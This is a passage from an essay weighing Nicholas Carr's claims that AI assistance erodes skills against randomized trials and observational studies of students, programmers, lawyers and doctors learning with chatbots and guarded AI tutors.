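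Carr's later essays go further and describe economic power, which answers the complaint that he sees only bad ideas. In the passages Nielsen collected, he describes social media platforms looking for the cheapest content users will accept, and Spotify testing how far it can replace musicians with slop. He writes that media companies profit as people come to depend on them, and that the designers of AI systems "seem destined to set the terms for how we think". But this mostly explains what companies offer. Carr still explains why people accept it in terms of desire. "We're the machine's makers before we're its victims," he writes in "Botched Little Animals". That "we" includes both the head of an AI company and a student with a night job, though they didn't have an equal part in making the machine.

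Kelly and Burkell note that OpenAI made the paid version of ChatGPT free for college students in the United States and Canada around final exams in the spring of 2025. A student with two papers due and a shift to work can understand what writing is for and still take the offer. Carr is probably right about what she will miss, but he says little about how she would find the time to write the papers herself.

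### Two reasons to keep a skill

Carr gives two reasons for keeping a skill and often doesn't separate them. The first is that people need skills to direct machines, check them and take over "when the computer fails", a phrase from the subtitle of his 2013 essay. The second is that a skill is worth having for its own sake. The New Atlantis quotes a line from the same essay in which he says the implications "go well beyond safety", because the tasks people hand over shape their lives.

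Many people find the first reason sufficient. In *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation*, Hendrick (2026) returns to Bainbridge's article on operators and argues optimistically that people's role will grow as AI spreads. Appiah expects expertise to move from writing the first draft to editing it.

Better AI weakens the case for human checkers, who are useful only if they catch more errors than they introduce. Appiah describes an experiment in which software was better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews. When people made the decision with the software's advice, they second-guessed it too often and made the results worse. As machines improve, more tasks will be like that one. Other software can also do some of the checking, as Lean did with the Unique Games proof. Where people are still needed as a backup, a few experts may be enough, so this need doesn't justify making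 every student write about 1807. The need to direct machines should last longer, because greater capability doesn't ensure that people ask for the right thing. Carr likes a warning about this by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, quoted by Nielsen, that machines will do what people ask and not what they ought to ask.

The second reason holds however good the machine is. In the 19th century, Appiah writes, a family that wanted to hear a Brahms symphony at home played it themselves, with four hands at one piano. The gramophone gave them a real orchestra, far better than their own playing, and the pianos went unused. They lost the close knowledge of a piece that comes from practicing it. A better recording can't supply that knowledge, and doesn't make it worth any less. The physicist Victor Weisskopf made a similar complaint when colleagues brought him printouts of their simulations, telling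 them that the computer understood the answer but he didn't think they did.

People may have reason to practice difficult things because doing so makes their lives better. That doesn't justify preserving every skill, since hardly anyone wants to do long division for its own sake. It also makes Morozov's objection harder to avoid. If practice improves people's lives, it matters a great deal who has time for it, and for many people school is the best chance they will get.

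## What studies show about learning and skill with AI help

Researchers can test Carr's claim that a B student with AI does A work while turning into a C student by letting some students practice with a chatbot, then giving everyone the same test without it. Several teams have done this, mostly with GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The results conflict, largely because students differed in what they asked the chatbot to do and how much time they still spent on the work.

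### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal PNAS in 2025, reports the trial closest to Carr's example. Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics and then took an exam without help. One group practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. A second used a guarded tutor, also built on GPT-4, that drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third practiced without AI.

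In practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the students without AI last, even though they had learned more than the chatbot group and about as much as the tutor group.

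The 17% drop was a loss of only about five marks out of a hundred, because the exam was hard and the average was around 30, as implied by figures in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Contractor and Reyes convert the drop to 0.19 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread. A gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation moves a student from the middle of the class to ahead of 60% of it.

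According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most students with the ordinary chatbot just asked it for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. So some of them may have done badly because they copied mistakes. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students would have less reason to try the problems themselves.

### Students who learned more

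Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use GPT-4o. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, the students who had worked without it averaged 56.3%, and those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the group that had been allowed to use AI led by 3.9 points, which could be chance, and also wrote somewhat better new essays without AI.

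The first result probably overstates how much the chatbot helped. More students in the AI group broke the rules during that test, though nobody did a week later. Leaving out everyone who admitted breaking them cuts the gain by almost half.

Carr would have expected the students who had to write every sentence themselves to do better. But an assistant who read the chat logs for the researchers found that 61% of the students who used the chatbot had only worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, and just 9% had it do the work for them. Those 9% handed in much better essays than the group without AI, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote alone. This fits Carr's argument, but the 9% were only about half a dozen people, and they chose to use the chatbot that way.

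Kestin and colleagues (2025) also found gains, with a tutor designed on the principles of active learning. In their crossover trial, 194 Harvard physics students each learned one topic from the tutor and another in an active-learning class, which is a demanding comparison. The students learned more from the tutor in less time, as *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports. But the test measured only what they knew right after the lesson, and *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against generalizing about AI tutoring from either this trial or the Turkish one.

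Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomized trials that compared students with and without AI on unaided tests. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations. So Carr's statement that AI "discourages learning" is wrong as a general rule about students who have set aside time to learn.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Wang and Fan pooled 51 studies and reported a larger gain in learning from ChatGPT, 0.867 standard deviations. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* objected that Wang and Fan had extracted data from the studies incorrectly. The publisher retracted the meta-analysis about a year after it came out, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Alarming findings need the same scrutiny. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) describes a paper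 whose bar chart didn't match its labels.

### Homework over two years

At Middlebury, students who finished early had to stay in the room, so they gained little by rushing, whereas a teenager who finishes homework early can go out.

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county for 30 months, up to June 2025. The students chose their own AI tools, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and about 80% had used one by the end. The researchers compared each student's scores before and after they started using AI with those of classmates who never did. Six months after starting, students' homework scores had risen by 18% and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Among students who had started at least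 two years earlier, scores were 24% lower on the high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam.

Exam scores suffered mostly among AI users who finished their homework faster than the quickest students without AI. This group made up 81% of users after the first few months. Users who spent as long on homework as other students scored about as well on exams as students without AI.

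People have drawn opposite lessons from that last finding. *The Economist* suggested that AI can make learning more productive for those who use it intelligently. *The 50 Percent Problem*, a Substack essay, replies that holding study time constant leaves out the problem, which is that students studied less, and that those who kept up their hours gained nothing from AI either. The essay is right about what a school should expect if it lets students use chatbots as they please. But the finding suggests that having a chatbot doesn't harm a student who keeps doing the work, which is closer to Carr's argument about skipped effort than to the essay's description of AI as "cognitive cancer".

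This wasn't an experiment, and the direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. The students reported their own starting dates. Teachers told them to check when they had registered with each AI tool, but the researchers couldn't see whether they did. A teenager who is losing interest in school may also take up a chatbot and stop studying in the same month. The researchers answer that they found only five drops this large among students without AI. But the time saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of the students' weekly study time, which seems too little to lower their exam scores by a fifth. Strömberg and colleagues think homework is unusually valuable practice and that these students probably cut corners elsewhere too. Oddly, the estimated loss was also largest in early 2023, at about 25%, when the tools were weakest, and had shrunk to 16% by June 2025. The researchers think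 students or teachers may have been adapting.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of data, millions of records from a commercial learning platform covering almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that a chatbot can easily answer with problems that it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work, because a general slump in motivation should affect all of these, while cheating with a chatbot should affect only some. According to a summary in *PAUSE* (2026), study time fell sharply on the problems that chatbots can answer, and students later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered.

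*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports a smaller randomized trial in which 120 Brazilian business students had two weeks to prepare a talk on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4). In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%. The ChatGPT group had also studied less, for an average of 3.2 hours against 5.8. Adjusting for study time shrinks the gap from 11 points to 6.5, so the hours seem to explain a good part of it. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the other group had avoided AI. Barcaui also drew curves in which the ChatGPT users forget faster, but he hadn't tested anyone at the start and assumed that both groups began with perfect knowledge.

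The time students put in explains a lot of the disagreement between these studies. An ordinary chatbot helped on average when researchers fixed the time, as at Middlebury. But when students could stop as soon as they had something to hand in, many stopped early and learned less. The Turkish trial shows that students can also learn less within a single 90-minute session if the answers are easy enough to copy.

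### Essays and memory

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, is probably the best-known study of writing with AI. The researchers had 54 people write essays over four months, some with ChatGPT, some with a search engine and some with no tool, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain moves together. They felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

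In the last session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written without tools used it. The former ChatGPT users showed less connectivity than expected, which the researchers called a sign of under-engagement. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in this session. They were split between the two groups.

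In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticize the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. They also doubt that other researchers could reproduce the analysis. Even perfect recordings would be hard to interpret, because lower brain activity during a task doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to do more. Someone who pastes in a paragraph is doing less than someone who composes one, so her brain would probably be less busy.

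The participants' trouble quoting their essays is better evidence for Carr, and it doesn't depend on the electrode readings. The generation effect would predict it, since the participants hadn't produced many of the words themselves. But remembering an essay's wording is different from understanding its subject. The Middlebury students with AI access spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and a week later they knew at least as much about their topics as the students without it.

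### Programmers, lawyers and doctors

Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to solve small problems with a code library they had never used, gave some of them an AI assistant, and then tested everyone without AI. Contractor and Reyes report that the programmers who had used the assistant scored substantially worse. Those who had asked it to explain the code it wrote did better than those who just let it write, though this may be because careful programmers are more likely to ask for explanations. The blogger jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, objects that the experiment mixes two questions, whether AI speeds up the work and how it affects learning. This is a fair complaint, because a person trying to finish a task may not be trying to learn from it. But Carr worries about junior employees in that position, because they have to learn on the job.

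These programmers knew how to program but had never learned this library, so they failed to form a new skill rather than losing an old one. Carr concedes that in medicine AI is most useful to someone who already has deep expertise. A trial by Autor and colleagues (2026), which Contractor and Reyes also describe, gives this some support. An AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. However, Cruces and colleagues (2026) found that adults with less education kept some of their gains on a task after they no longer had the AI.

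There is less evidence that experts lose a skill they already have. Appiah's example of doctors who may have become slightly worse at finding polyps on their own comes from a 2025 study of clinics in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the months before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% to 22%.

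A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors at clinics without AI might also have got worse over the same months for some unrelated reason, but the study didn't include any such clinics. The comparison also can't distinguish a loss of skill from a lapse of attention. Doctors used to software that marks the polyps may look less carefully when it is off, and might recover after a week without it. That would be complacency, which Carr also warns about, but it would be much easier to fix than a loss of skill.

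### Guarded tutors and Carr's remedy

In the Turkish trial, the guarded tutor applied Carr's remedy of shared control by making students do the hard part themselves. It removed almost all the harm. But the students who used it learned no more than those without AI, even though they had done more than twice as well during practice.

Other teams have compared freer and more restricted uses of AI. The figures below, from Contractor and Reyes, show how each group scored on an unaided test relative to students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

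| Subject and place | Freer use | Restricted or guided use |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Turkey | −0.19 | −0.01 (hints, no answers) |
| Programming, Munich | −0.01 | −0.07 (guarded tutor) |
| Construction engineering | +0.09 | +0.86 (a set framework for prompts) |
| Esperanto, Nottingham | +0.04 | −0.12 (written advice on using AI to learn) |
| Economics, Berlin | +0.34 | +0.13 (AI only after ten minutes of reading) |

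Restrictions clearly helped in Turkey and among the engineering students, but made no clear difference in Munich or Nottingham. The Berlin trial fits Carr's argument least well. It resembles his idea that doctors should make their own decision before they consult the software, but the students who had to wait did worse than those who could ask questions from the start, though the difference may be due to chance. One likely explanation is that restrictions help only students who would otherwise have copied. The Berlin students were reading a textbook for an exam and had no assignment that the AI could do for them.

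The best results for a guarded tutor over a longer period come from Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. For eight weeks in late 2025, half the classrooms spent about half their mathematics lessons with Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that mostly asks questions. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro. Students sought a direct answer in 5% of conversations, and 2% of the chatbot's messages gave one. On an unaided test, students in these classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations over the others, though the true effect could plausibly range from almost nothing to nearly half a standard deviation.

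Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write and score the tests. Google also doesn't attribute the gains to the software alone, since teachers planned each lesson, had students share a device in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most, which counts against the hope that AI tutors will help weaker students catch up.

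Nobody yet knows how long such gains last. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British schools in which human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before students saw them, and says that measuring longer-term effects will take a different approach. For *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates attempt problems with AI help before being taught the material, and followed them for seven weeks. Akgun and Toker concluded that whether the early benefit lasts depends on how students practice afterwards.

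So Carr's remedy can work, at least in a classroom. It is harder to see how it would work at home, where students can easily switch from the guarded tutor to a chatbot that will do the whole assignment. Most of the Chinese students seem to have asked for answers, though they were free to ask for hints.

### Anecdotes and experiments

In 2008 Carr admitted that anecdotes prove little, but he has also argued that they can teach more than surveys and experiments do. The student he quotes who can't do her assignments without ChatGPT is a good example, because she can explain why she doesn't stop using it, which researchers can't learn by comparing average test scores. Liu and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of what her account suggests. In three experiments described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, people who had used AI for mathematics or reading gave up sooner on later tasks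 without it and did worse on them.

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and engineering in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. These surveys depend on students answering honestly, though. At Middlebury, 17% of the students with AI access said they had used it for drafting, but the chat logs showed that 29% had.

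Personal experience is also a poor guide to how much AI helps or harms. The Middlebury students who hadn't been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the students in Turkey who learned less with the ordinary chatbot didn't notice. A student can't compare what she learned with what she would have learned some other way, so researchers use randomized trials to make that comparison.

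Trials measure what can be tested, and they have covered algebra, Python and gene editing, mostly over a few hours or weeks. None measured whether a father who lets a chatbot write his wedding toast understands his daughter less well than one who struggles through it himself. On questions like that, both Carr and those who disagree with him have little except anecdotes to go on.
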